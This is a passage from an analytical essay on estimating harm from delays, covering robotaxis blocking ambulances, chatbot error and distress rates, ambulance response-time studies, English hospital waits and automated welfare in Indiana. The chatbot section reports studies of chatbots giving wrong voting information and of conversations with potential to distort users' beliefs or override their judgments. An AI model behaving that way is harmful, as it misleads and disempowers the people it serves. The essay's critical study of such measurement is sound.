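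The stop limits in San Francisco's proposal also miss short delays, even when they add up. Suppose one company's cars hold up ten ambulances for 110 seconds each, and another's hold up one ambulance for three minutes. Only the second company has a stop over two minutes, although the first caused more than 18 minutes of delay in total. The ten short delays would count as obstructions if the crews reported them, but crews are least likely to report short delays.

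A long stop may delay nobody, for example when a car stalls on a quiet street at 4 a.m. A count of long stops is best treated as a surrogate outcome, an easily observed measure that stands in for the one that matters. It is useful only if reducing it also reduces the time that emergency crews lose. A company could meet the two-minute limit by making its cars creep forward every 100 seconds, which would not help an ambulance behind them.

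SFCTA's reporting template would help with some of this. It has fields for the time, location and duration in seconds of every unplanned stop, and a yes-or-no field for whether the car obstructed first responders. A city could match those entries to its ambulance records to see which crews were nearby. The template lacks fields for how long the crew was delayed and how urgent the call was, the most important facts for estimating harm. Live in the Future sensibly suggests that cities ask companies how many encounters delayed a crew by at least 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

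### Chatbots

Chatbot companies can count messages and users almost perfectly, but someone has to decide which conversations were harmful. The harm rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated per message or per user.

The simplest way to monitor a deployed system for errors is to ask it questions directly. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

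The 14% is the share of the testers' own questions that got a wrong answer. The share of voters who got one depends on what they ask and which chatbot they use. At the error rates in the test, about 12% of voters' answers would be wrong if nine in ten voters used ChatGPT and the rest used Claude, and 31% if the proportions were reversed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

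A wrong answer about voting doesn't always lead to a lost vote. An outdated registration deadline does no harm to someone who registered years ago, and some people will check the deadline with their county. To find out how many people failed to vote, researchers would have to follow the people who asked.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated from real use that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

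OpenAI searched for these signs using definitions it had developed with mental health clinicians. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would by itself produce two-thirds of the 0.15%. Clinicians who graded the model's replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

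The share of users who show signs of suicidal intent over a year could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, though that figure, unlike the one for users, included implicit signs.

The bigger limitation is that all these figures measure the users' condition, and many people would be in distress even if they had never used a chatbot. OpenAI separately tested how well its model replied. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a reliable count of people harmed. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate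 in ordinary use could be much lower, and a reply that falls short of the standard may still do no damage.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring something the chatbot does. It used an automated classifier to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to leave people with distorted beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for replaced value judgments in about one in 2,100, and for actions against the person's values in about one in 6,000.

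These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. If everyone had 20 conversations a week and the severe cases were spread evenly, a rate of one in 1,300 conversations would mean that about 1.5% of users had at least one severe conversation in a given week, ten times OpenAI's share for suicidal intent. If the cases were concentrated among a few heavy users, the share would be far smaller.

| Figure | Denominator | Who or what applied the label | What is missing |
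|---|---|---|---|
| Voting test, 14% | Answers to the testers' questions | The testers | Whether anyone acted on a wrong answer |
| OpenAI, 0.15% and 0.07% | Users active in a week | OpenAI, using definitions developed with clinicians | Whether the chatbot made people better or worse |
| Anthropic, 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,000 | Conversations | An automated classifier | Whether the potential harm occurred |

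Anthropic's study measures the potential for disempowerment because a transcript usually ends before anyone can see what the person went on to do. Some users returned to say that they regretted acting on Claude's advice, but most people whose beliefs had become distorted would not know it. Users also tended to give favourable ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that relied on user ratings to find this kind of harm might miss it.

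Even the direction of a change can be hard to interpret. If the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent fell by half next year, the chatbot might have helped many of them recover, or they might have moved to a competitor or stopped mentioning suicide because they disliked the replies. The share could also rise because people in distress found the conversations helpful and came back more often.

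## Observational studies of response times and hospital waits

To estimate the harm from blocked ambulances, a city needs to know how much each lost minute raises the risk of death. Most of the evidence comes from observational studies, in which researchers compare patients who waited different lengths of time. Researchers don't assign the waits, so patients who waited longer may also differ in other ways. This problem is probably smallest for cardiac arrest, because dispatchers send the fastest response they can to nearly everyone whose heart has stopped.

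### Cardiac arrest

Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, analysed the records of 553,426 adults in Japan who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital between 2010 and 2014. The median response time was seven minutes. After adjusting for age, bystanders' actions and other factors, they found that each extra minute multiplied by 0.89 the odds of being alive a month after the arrest with no more than moderate disability from brain damage. It multiplied the odds of survival of any kind by 0.91.

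It is easy to misread a multiplier of 0.89 as a loss of 11 percentage points per minute. Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, so if a share p of patients would otherwise survive:

Survival after one more minute = 0.89p ÷ (1 − p + 0.89p)

At 10% survival, one more minute lowers the rate to about 9%, a loss of one percentage point. A loss of 11 points would be impossible because the starting rate is only 10%. The same multiplier also means more additional deaths where more patients survive to begin with.

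| Survival without the extra minute | Survival with it | Fewer survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 9.0% | 10 |
| 30% | 27.6% | 24 |

Only about 2% of the Japanese patients survived intact, so the first row is closest to their case. About 4% survived in any condition. At that rate, a multiplier of 0.91 means about 360 more deaths for every 100,000 cardiac arrest patients who wait a minute longer, compared with 100 in the invented example.

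Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, studied 4,278 patients in Taipei and reported that each minute of delay reduced the chance of leaving hospital alive by 7%. This is also a relative fall, based on an odds multiplier of 0.93. Since only 6.7% of the patients survived, the absolute loss was about 0.4 percentage points for each minute, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 0.7.

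At one point the Taipei paper mistakenly describes a 40% reduction in survival for "every minute" of delay in the slowest group. The figure actually compares everyone who waited at least 11 minutes with everyone who waited less than 8.

The Taipei result also concerns a different delay, the time until a crew with advanced training arrived, which had a median of nine minutes. A first ambulance usually arrived sooner, at a median of five minutes, and even a basic crew could use a defibrillator. The 7% therefore mostly reflects the harm of waiting for a second, more skilled crew, and it may understate the harm of delaying the first.

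Both averages combine very different patients. In Taipei, roughly one patient in ten had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. About 28% of these patients survived, and each minute of delay lowered their survival rate by nearly two percentage points. Another 71% had no electrical activity in the heart. Fewer than 3% of them survived, and delay made no detectable difference. Most of this group had presumably passed their time limit before anyone could have reached them.

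The true effect of response time could be larger or smaller than these studies suggest. Both studies adjusted for the heart rhythm that the crew found, but a rhythm that a shock could correct tends to fade while the patient waits. The adjustment may therefore leave out some of the harm from delay, because it treats a patient whose rhythm faded during the wait as someone who was always hard to save. But slow ambulances may serve remote areas where patients also reach hospital later, which would exaggerate the effect of response time.

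In Japan, patients who received a defibrillator shock from a bystander were clearly more likely to survive intact than those who received no help, provided the ambulance came within 13 minutes. For chest compressions without a shock, the limit was 11 minutes. But faster help does not always save lives. In a randomised trial in Denmark reported by the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026), calling nearby volunteers increased bystander defibrillation but did not improve survival, in an area where ambulances already arrived in about seven minutes.

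### Why the fastest ambulances have the highest death rates

Most people who call an ambulance are not in cardiac arrest. Researchers in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, studied 182,895 people who called between 2014 and 2018 and for whom dispatchers sent an ambulance with lights and sirens. Before any adjustment, the share who died within 30 days looked like this:

| Response time in minutes | All patients | Patients in cardiac arrest |
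|---|---|---|
| Under 6.4 | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| 6.4 to 8.6 | 7.5% | 86.7% |
| 8.6 to 11.8 | 6.6% | 87.7% |
| Over 11.8 | 5.5% | 85.5% |

In the middle column, patients who got the fastest ambulance responses had 3,500 more deaths per 100,000 than those who got the slowest. The fastest responses probably went to the sickest callers, even among calls with lights and sirens. This confounding by indication is a much more likely explanation than faster ambulances causing deaths.

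To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 10,000 patients get a fast response and another 10,000 get a slow one. The slow response raises critically ill patients' risk of death from 20% to 21% and doesn't affect the other patients.

| | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients | 4,000, of whom 800 die | 2,000, of whom 420 die |
| Other patients | 6,000, of whom 120 die | 8,000, of whom 160 die |
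| Overall death rate | 9.2% | 5.8% |

The delay kills 20 people in the slow group, yet that group's death rate is 3.4 percentage points lower than the fast group's. Researchers would find the true effect if they could compare critically ill patients only with one another. But suppose the call record correctly classifies only 90% of critically ill patients and 90% of the others. Among patients it marks as critically ill, 17.4% die after a fast response and 15.2% after a slow one. Among the rest, the rates are 3.2% and 2.5%. The delay still appears to reduce deaths in both severity categories, even though the record of severity is fairly good.

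When the Copenhagen researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and the symptoms that callers reported, the apparent benefit of a slow ambulance disappeared, and the odds multiplier for death was 1.00. This is a null result, but the adjustment is unlikely to have removed exactly the right amount of bias. If, among patients of the same age with the same symptoms, the slower ambulances still went to slightly healthier people, the result hides some real harm.

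Even if no bias remained, the null result would not rule out every harm. The confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.00, presumably for each extra minute. That would exclude an increase of 0.1 percentage points per minute, as in the invented example with 100,000 patients, which would give a multiplier of about 1.015. But harm confined to cardiac arrests could still go undetected. The death rate for cardiac arrest patients rose by 3.6 points between the fastest group and the third, or very roughly 0.7 points per minute. If 4% of all patients were in cardiac arrest and nobody else suffered from the delay, each extra minute would cause about 28 extra deaths per 100,000 patients. The multiplier would then be about 1.004, which rounds to the interval's upper limit of 1.00.

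Deaths from cardiac arrest dropped again in the slowest group, which doesn't fit the pattern. Perhaps some of these patients were still conscious when they called, so dispatchers treated them as less urgent, and their hearts stopped only later.

### North Denmark and the 2025 review

A study of North Denmark, a largely rural and suburban region, measured the time from dispatch to arrival at hospital, which had a median of 47 minutes. It found no overall link between this time and deaths within a day or a month among 18,709 patients whom crews drove to hospital with lights and sirens. Among patients with suspected heart conditions, those who arrived more than an hour after dispatch had 0.61 times the odds of dying within a day, compared with those who arrived within half an hour.

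The researchers suggested that crews drive some heart patients past the nearest hospital to a specialist centre that can reopen a blocked artery. Those longer trips lead to better treatment, so they are weak evidence about the effect of delays caused by a car in the way. The explanation is incomplete, because long times looked just as protective among heart patients who went to less specialised hospitals. Confounding could also explain that result, if crews take more time with stable patients and rush those who are dying.

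They also tried a method called the g-formula, which predicts each patient's risk at every possible journey time and then averages the predictions. The result can resemble that of a randomised trial only if the researchers have measured every important difference between the patients. They had data on age, sex and other illnesses, but not on how sick each patient was that day.

The North Denmark result is weak evidence that delay is harmless for two further reasons. The main analysis covered people whom crews drove to hospital, so it probably left out most of the 1,948 who died before they could be moved, including any who died because the ambulance came late. Some conditions also had too few patients to tell whether delay mattered. For suspected strokes, the plausible effect of taking more than an hour ranged from about halving the odds of death to almost quadrupling them.

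Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, reviewed 115 studies of 691,056 patients, more than a quarter of whom came from the Copenhagen study. Three-quarters of the studies were about cardiac arrest, and only two were randomised trials. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and concluded that it did not establish a link between response times and survival. They noted that observational studies of this quality cannot account for confounding by indication.

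Across 27 studies, the review's average odds multiplier for survival after cardiac arrest was 1.02, with a range from 0.86 to 1.21. This seems to contradict the Japanese result. But more than 99% of the variation among those studies reflected differences in their methods, patients or ambulance services rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how a minute of response time affects survival in any particular city. The review cannot have included the Japanese analysis, which had three times as many patients as the review's largest study (182,895).

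For cardiac arrest, the Japanese slope is probably the better guide. It comes from one national system with one definition of response time, agrees with the rise in Copenhagen up to about 12 minutes, and has an obvious biological explanation. For other emergencies, the reviewers are right that nobody can yet give a reliable slope. They add that response time may not matter much for the vast majority of ambulance missions, which is plausible, but slow responses could still cause many deaths on the rest.

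### Waiting for a hospital bed

Jones and co-authors (2022) made the largest attempt so far to count deaths from a diffuse delay. They studied 5.2 million patients admitted to hospital from England's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018, and measured how long each patient took to move to a ward after arriving. They used a statistical model to predict how many patients would die within 30 days, based on age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses, earlier hospital visits, time of arrival and how crowded the department was. They then compared predicted and actual deaths at each length of wait.

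Among patients who waited more than about five hours, more died than the model predicted, and the excess grew with the wait. *JC*, a review of the study on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, lists the ratios of actual to predicted deaths. The last two columns convert these ratios into risks, using the study's overall death rate of 8.71%.

| Time from arrival to ward | One extra death per | Extra risk in percentage points | Relative increase |
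|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 hours | 191 patients | 0.52 | 6% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 82 patients | 1.22 | 14% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 72 patients | 1.39 | 16% |

The study's summary highlights an 8% increase, which appears to be the difference between 6% and 14%. This is a relative change, as with cardiac arrest. A reader who mistook it for percentage points would expect one extra death for every 12 or 13 patients.

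The "extra" deaths in the last column are those above the number the model predicts for average patients with similar characteristics, including some who also waited a long time. A comparison with patients who got a bed promptly would probably give a larger excess.

Between the first and last rows, the risk of death rises by 0.87 percentage points over roughly five hours, or about three deaths per 100,000 patients for each extra minute. This is around a hundredth of the increase per minute for cardiac arrest in Japan. But hospital waits last for hours and affect over a million patients a year in England, so the total number of deaths could still be very large.

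### From one in 72 to 15,860 deaths

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors in the UK, uses the last ratio to estimate deaths across England. It takes the number of patients who waited 12 hours or more and divides by 72. The arithmetic is correct, but the group of patients has changed:

| Year | Patients counted | Number | Divided by 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
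| 2022 | Everyone who waited at least 12 hours | 1,656,206 | 23,003 |
| 2024 | Only those waiting for a ward bed | About 1.2 million | 16,644 |
| 2025 | Only those waiting for a ward bed | 1,141,944 | 15,860 |

RCEM (2023) included people who went home after their long wait, although Jones and co-authors had studied only patients admitted to hospital. RCEM (2025) narrowed the calculation to the 69.2% who were waiting for admission, and RCEM's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) did the same. With the old method, the figure for deaths in 2025 would have been 23,452, slightly higher than in 2022. Because the method changed, the published figure for 2025 was almost a third lower than the one for 2022.

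RCEM also reports that deaths linked to long waits rose almost tenfold in a decade, from 1,657 in 2015. If it divided the number of long waits by 72 in both years, the increase comes entirely from the rise in long waits. The calculation used no data on deaths in 2015 or 2025, so the estimate would be the same even if hospitals had become much better at protecting patients who wait.

The figures behind the ratio are slightly inconsistent. Jones and co-authors report an overall death rate of 8.71%, but their totals of 433,962 deaths and 5,249,891 patients give 8.3%. With the lower rate, the ratio would be about one in 76, and the estimate for 2025 would fall by about 5%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what the ratio means.

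### Whether the waits caused the deaths

RCEM's estimate assumes that waiting caused all the excess deaths. The model could not adjust for how ill patients were when they arrived, because the national records didn't include measurements such as blood pressure or oxygen levels. St Emlyn's points out that sicker patients often spend longer in the emergency department because staff are still treating them or they need a scarce high-dependency bed. If so, some of the patients who waited longest would have died even without the long wait.

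A modest difference in illness could account for the entire excess. Suppose a severe infection triples the risk of death and the model doesn't adjust for it. If 20% of the patients who waited 8 to 12 hours had such an infection, compared with 10% of patients overall, the long waiters would have a death rate about 17% higher even if waiting did no harm. If wards instead take the sickest patients first, as ambulances do, the bias runs the other way and the true harm of waiting is larger than the study's estimate.

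The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used better data in *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025). The data covered 6.7 million people who visited major emergency departments in 2021 and early 2022, including those who went home, but excluded patients who needed immediate treatment. ONS also adjusted for why patients came, whether they arrived by ambulance, and how they had rated their own health in the census. The odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high for people who spent six hours in the department as for those who spent two, and 2.1 times as high for those who spent twelve.

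The link persists after much more thorough adjustment, but illness still seems to explain some of it. The steepest relative increase was among people who came in about their eyes, whose odds of death were 7.9 times as high after 12 hours as after two. Most people with eye complaints probably leave quickly, and the few who stay for 12 hours have something more serious, such as a stroke that affects their vision. This is a more plausible explanation than the wait itself being that deadly. ONS warns that it cannot say with certainty whether longer times cause more deaths.

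The relative increase in the odds of death was greatest among younger patients. For patients aged 20, the odds were 4.6 times as high after 12 hours as after two, but only 0.02% died after a two-hour stay, so the increase amounts to about one extra death per 1,400 patients. For patients aged 80, 0.8% died after a two-hour stay, so even a doubling of that rate would mean one extra death per 125 patients.

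The four-hour target for English emergency departments is another complication. Staff try hard to move patients before the deadline, so those who remain afterwards may differ from those who left just before it. Patients who miss the deadline may also get less attention. According to St Emlyn's, this behaviour is more likely than any biological change to explain why risk starts rising shortly after four hours. If the target had been six hours, the rise might have started later.

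Still, long waits very likely kill some patients. In a full department, patients may get antibiotics late, and staff can't easily watch someone lying in a corridor. Older patients can become confused after many hours without daylight or sleep. Many finally move to a ward at night, when there are fewer staff. Moulton, one of Jones's co-authors, says in Relias Media's *Long Waits Raise Risk of Death for Admitted Patients* that cause and effect are very difficult to prove, but there are good reasons to limit stays to five or six hours.

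A more recent study, Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), measured waits only from the point when doctors had decided to admit the patient. This should remove some of the bias, because it leaves out the hours that staff spend diagnosing a complicated case. Among medical rather than surgical patients, the study found one extra death for every 69 who waited more than four hours for a bed. The decision to admit took 3.5 hours on average, so these patients typically spent at least 7.5 hours in the department, which puts the result close to the earlier ratio of one in 72. But the sickest patients may still wait longest for a suitable bed, so the agreement between the studies does not establish whether the waits caused the deaths.

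### Applying the ratio to longer waits

Jones and co-authors excluded everyone who waited more than 12 hours, because the recorded times were unreliable beyond that point. RCEM applies their ratio for 8 to 12 hours to the group they excluded. RCEM's *Nearly 1,000 deaths linked to long Emergency Department waits in Wales* obscures this extrapolation by describing one death per 72 patients as the ratio for waits of 12 hours or more.

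If waiting is the cause, this assumption probably makes the estimate too low, though it is hard to guess by how much. Neither large study suggests that the risk falls again after 12 hours, and RCEM reports that 489,138 people waited 24 hours or more in 2025. Extending a straight line from the table would put the extra risk after 18 hours at about 2.8 percentage points, or one death per 36 patients. But the increase between the last two rows is much smaller than the previous one, and the odds in the ONS data also climbed more slowly after six hours, so the curve may be levelling off. RCEM's estimate also leaves out everyone who waited between 5 and 12 hours, some of whom would have died because of the delay.

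Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The ratio is based on data from 2016 to 2018, when only about 3% of admitted patients waited more than 12 hours. By 2022, a tenth of all visits to major departments lasted that long. The people who wait 12 hours today may be more typical patients than those who did then, and departments are probably more crowded. The study also counted only each patient's first admission. If RCEM's totals include repeat visits, the estimate counts someone with three long waits in a year three times, which could overstate the number of deaths.

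RCEM's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England* calls the 15,860 "avoidable deaths", which claims more than the ratio would support even if it were causal. An excess of deaths after 30 days doesn't show whether the patients lost weeks of life or decades. Avoiding the deaths would also require enough beds for everyone, since giving one patient a bed sooner can leave another waiting longer. Howlett and colleagues argue that hospitals could manage this without building more wards. In their data, each hour spent waiting for a bed was associated with an extra 2.15 hours in hospital afterwards, so clearing the queue once might free enough beds to keep it clear. Their argument also depends on the waits causing the longer stays.

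RCEM calls its estimate conservative, which is fair because it leaves out some patients, but it also assumes that waiting caused all of the excess deaths. If waiting caused only half of them, the estimate for 2025 would be 7,930 deaths, and if it caused a quarter, 3,965. Researchers could not find the right fraction from a larger database unless it also recorded how ill each patient was, but they can get closer by studying outside events that change waiting times for sick and healthy patients alike.

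## Natural experiments with delay and added friction

A city marathon closes roads for a morning and forces ambulances to detour, but its date is unrelated to who has a heart attack nearby. Epidemiologists call this a natural experiment, in which an outside event or rule varies people's exposure for reasons unrelated to them. Researchers can compare everyone who fell ill on race day with everyone who fell ill on an ordinary day. Crews hurry most for the sickest callers on both days, so this comparison largely avoids the confounding by indication that distorts ordinary comparisons of fast and slow ambulances.

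The comparison is fair only if the event doesn't change the mix of patients. It isolates the effect of delay only if the event doesn't harm patients in other ways, such as by crowding hospitals with injured runners.

### Marathons and heart attacks

Jena and co-authors (2017) studied Medicare patients aged 65 and over who were admitted to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 US cities between 2002 and 2012. Of the 1,145 patients admitted on marathon days, 323 (28.2%) died within 30 days. Of the 11,074 admitted on the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after, 2,757 (24.9%) did. The difference of 3.3 percentage points amounts to about 38 extra deaths, with a plausible range from 8 to 69.

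The two groups of patients seem to have been similar. The cities averaged 10.6 of these admissions on a marathon day and 10.5 on other days. The rise in deaths also appeared among people with at least five chronic illnesses, few of whom could have been running. In a separate registry of ambulance trips, journeys to hospital before noon took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon days, an increase of about a third. There was no delay in the evening, after the roads had reopened, or in areas away from the route.

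These figures don't give a reliable estimate of how much each lost minute adds to the risk of death. Dividing 3.3 percentage points by 4.4 minutes gives 0.75 points per minute, but the 4.4 minutes come from different records than the deaths and cover only morning ambulance drives to hospital. In an interview for TCTMD's *Running a Risk*, Jena said that 25% of the patients had driven themselves to hospital, and that their delays were probably large and certainly longer than those of the ambulances. If these patients lost 30 minutes each and everyone else lost 4.4, the average delay was almost 11 minutes, and the estimate falls to about 0.3 points per minute. Crews the city had assigned to the race may also have been unavailable elsewhere.

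The small number of patients on marathon days also makes the size of the effect uncertain. A difference of less than about 2.6 points would not have been statistically significant, so if the true rise were one point, the study could have reported a significant increase only by overestimating it. The marathon study is therefore good evidence that obstructed roads can kill heart patients, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of deaths per minute of delay.

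### Ambulance crews off sick

A more recent study covered far more patients and found a much smaller effect. Researchers at the universities of York and Surrey analysed more than 11 million ambulance journeys to emergency departments in England between 2013 and 2018. Deaths within 24 hours of arrival rose by 0.78% when unexpected sickness among ambulance staff was higher than usual (University of York, *NHS patients more likely to die when ambulance crews off sick*, 2026).

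This is presumably a relative increase, so the relative risk is about 1.008, compared with 1.02 in the invented example. If 1% of patients normally died within a day, there would be one extra death for every 12,800 patients. This is probably the closest real counterpart to the invented delay.

The researchers compared patients at the same hospital whose ambulances came from different stations, some with more staff off sick than others. This keeps differences between hospitals from distorting the result. They also looked at planned absences such as annual leave and found no comparable effect. Managers can arrange cover for a holiday weeks ahead, but not for someone who calls in sick that morning, which suggests that the harm comes from unexpected staff shortages.

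The check on planned leave can't rule out every other explanation. Flu can keep ambulance crews at home and make their patients sicker in the same week, but it doesn't cause annual leave. Comparing stations that serve the same hospital accounts for an outbreak across the whole area, but not for one concentrated around a single station. The effect was larger in busy winter periods, which fits either an overstretched service or flu.

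Even if staff shortages caused the deaths, delay may not be the only reason. The remaining crews may also have been tired or working with unfamiliar partners. The university's announcement gives no figure for the minutes lost, so nobody can use it to calculate deaths per minute. The data also cover only patients who reached an emergency department. Anyone who died at home waiting for an ambulance is missing, which probably makes the estimate too low.

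A policy in England tested the effect of shorter delays. In December 2022 the government introduced a £700 million fund to help hospitals discharge patients sooner and free up beds. Yuan reports that ambulances then spent half as long waiting to hand over patients and reached the most critical cases 2.5 minutes faster. Survival after 30 days rose by 3.6%. But the response times are compared with those just before the money arrived, in the middle of a difficult winter, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Extra beds could also have saved lives inside the hospital, so the whole rise in survival can't be attributed to faster ambulances.

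### Instrumental variables in a Norwegian hospital

Crowding in an emergency department changes from hour to hour, which provides many small natural experiments. *The effect of emergency department delays on 30-day mortality in Central Norway* (Asheim, Nilsen and colleagues, 2019) used this variation to study 165,183 arrivals at a university hospital between 2011 and 2018. As with the Copenhagen ambulances, staff had hurried the sickest patients through, so a simple comparison would have suggested that waiting was good for patients. About 6% of those who stayed less than an hour died within 30 days, and the risk fell considerably as stays grew longer.

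To get around this, the researchers used two instrumental variables, which are factors that change people's exposure but have no other connection to the outcome. One was how long earlier patients had waited for triage, the first assessment of urgency. The other was how many of those patients staff had graded red, the most urgent level. The researchers measured both over a three-hour window that ended 15 minutes before each new patient arrived, so the new patient could not have influenced either one. Each red patient in the window lengthened a new arrival's stay by 5.6 minutes on average.

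The basic calculation is a division:

Effect of one hour = difference in risk of death ÷ difference in average stay

In a hypothetical example, patients who arrive in quiet periods stay 2.6 hours on average and 3.40% of them die, while those who arrive in busy periods stay 3.1 hours and 3.45% die. Dividing the difference in mortality, 0.05 percentage points, by the half-hour difference in stay gives 0.1 percentage points per hour. Both groups include sick patients whom staff rushed through and healthier ones who waited, so the calculation does not compare long stays directly with short ones. Asheim and colleagues used a two-stage regression, which makes this calculation with both instruments at once and adjusts for age, medical specialty, time of day and season.

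They estimated that an extra hour changed the risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.54, and concluded that longer stays were not associated with a higher risk of death. That interval is wide for a diffuse harm, although they describe a slightly wider one as narrow in their abstract. If 100,000 patients each waited an extra hour, the result would be consistent with anything from 510 fewer deaths to 540 more.

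The English study of waits for a hospital bed implied an increase of about 0.17 points per hour, which is well inside that interval. The Norwegian result therefore does not contradict the English one, even though one study found no effect and the other led to estimates of thousands of deaths a year. The hospital systems also differ. Stays in Norway averaged 2.9 hours, while excess deaths in England appeared only after about five hours. Crowding in the Norwegian study mainly lengthened the wait for a first assessment, while many English patients had already been assessed by doctors and were waiting for a bed.

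The assumption most likely to fail is that red patients affect the others only by making them stay longer. When two doctors are resuscitating someone, they can't watch the rest of the department, and afterwards they may rush. Harm from either would look like harm from waiting. Since the estimate was close to zero, this would matter only if something else had cancelled out the harm.

Patients who stayed longer because of crowding were more likely to go home without being admitted, and Asheim and colleagues suggest that the extra time for tests and observation might explain this. If that time also revealed illnesses that a hurried doctor would have missed, waiting could have helped some patients and harmed others even though the average effect was near zero.

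The other main assumption is that busy and quiet periods bring in similar patients. Asheim and colleagues found no substantial link between their instruments and patients' age, sex, diagnosis or arrival by ambulance. They also found that the two instruments gave compatible estimates. These tests are reassuring, but no test can check for differences in illness that the hospital did not record, and two instruments with the same flaw would still give compatible estimates.

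Næss, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances*, used similar reasoning for ambulances in the same region. For each of 216,787 emergencies, they estimated the probability that an ambulance that would normally have responded was busy elsewhere. They compared emergencies in the same neighbourhood and year. Busy ambulances added an average of 1.61 minutes to the response time, 1.76 minutes in the countryside and 1.04 minutes in towns.

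Næss and colleagues had no patient data, so they could not tell whether the delays made anyone worse off. A city could still adapt their method to measure the delays that robotaxis cause, by comparing ambulance trips along the same streets at similar times, with and without a stalled car on the route. Unlike the fire department's reports, this comparison would also pick up very short delays.

### Faster ambulances and more deaths in Stockholm

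In Stockholm, a public company and private contractors both run ambulances. Dispatchers send the nearest suitable vehicle regardless of who owns it, so which company a patient gets depends largely on chance. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2021) compares patients who called from the same small area, roughly 190 by 140 metres, and finds no systematic relationship between the type of company and the characteristics of its patients.

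The contracts imposed fines if crews were not ready to leave within 90 seconds of an emergency dispatch, or within 180 seconds for less urgent calls, but no fines based on what happened to the patients. The region also monitored travel times closely.

Private crews were 8% faster to respond to dispatches and 7% faster to reach the patient. But their patients' risk of dying within three years was 0.42 percentage points higher on a baseline of 31%, a relative increase of 1.4%. Knutsson and Tyrefors calculate that this adds about 420 deaths among the patients private crews serve in a year, which implies roughly 100,000 patients. A manager who looked only at response times would have thought the private companies were doing better.

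The most likely explanation is that private crews more often failed to recognise serious illness. They judged their patients to be less ill, identified fewer heart and circulatory conditions, and left 32% more people at home. When the diagnosis was hard to get wrong, as in cardiac arrest, the two types of crew did not differ. Knutsson and Tyrefors suspect that the private companies saved money on staff, because their employees seemed to have less experience, work longer days and leave more often. The evidence for this is weaker, because some of the estimated staffing differences were too imprecise to be conclusive.

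The comparison reflects everything that differed between the companies, so it doesn't show that arriving sooner hurt anyone. The extra speed may well have saved a few lives while poor decisions at the scene caused more deaths than that.

It does show what can go wrong when a regulator sets a time limit. California's 30-second limit for answering the robotaxi hotline resembles Stockholm's 90-second rule. A company could meet California's limit by hiring people who answer quickly but have no authority to move the car. Response time is a surrogate outcome, and a company under pressure to improve it may cut back on something that matters more to patients.

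Time limits can still save lives. Gruber and co-authors (2018), cited by Knutsson and Tyrefors, studied a strict limit on waiting times in emergency departments. After it took effect, hospitals admitted more patients and mortality fell by 14%. One plausible reason for the difference from Stockholm is that hospitals could meet the limit only by dealing with patients sooner, while Stockholm's companies could avoid fines just by sending their crews out on time. For robotaxis, a limit on how long an ambulance stays blocked would be harder to enforce than a limit on how long the operator takes to answer the phone, but it would also be harder to meet without helping the patient.

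### Automated welfare in Indiana

Added friction can do harm even when speed doesn't matter, because some people never complete the extra steps. The clearest natural experiment predates modern AI. In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications for food aid (SNAP), cash support for poor families (TANF) and health insurance for people on low incomes (Medicaid). Online forms and call centres replaced local caseworkers who had known their clients and guided them through the paperwork.

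The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before performance problems halted the expansion. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes tens of thousands of unanswered calls and a backlog of nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. A single missing document could be enough for a denial. The notices didn't explain what was wrong, so people often didn't know what to correct.

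Wu and Meyer compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. They needed this comparison because the Great Recession was pushing more people onto assistance. Suppose enrolment rose from 10,000 to 10,200 in an automated county and from 10,000 to 12,000 in a similar county without the system. The first county's records alone would show slight growth, but its enrolment would be 15% lower than expected without the system.

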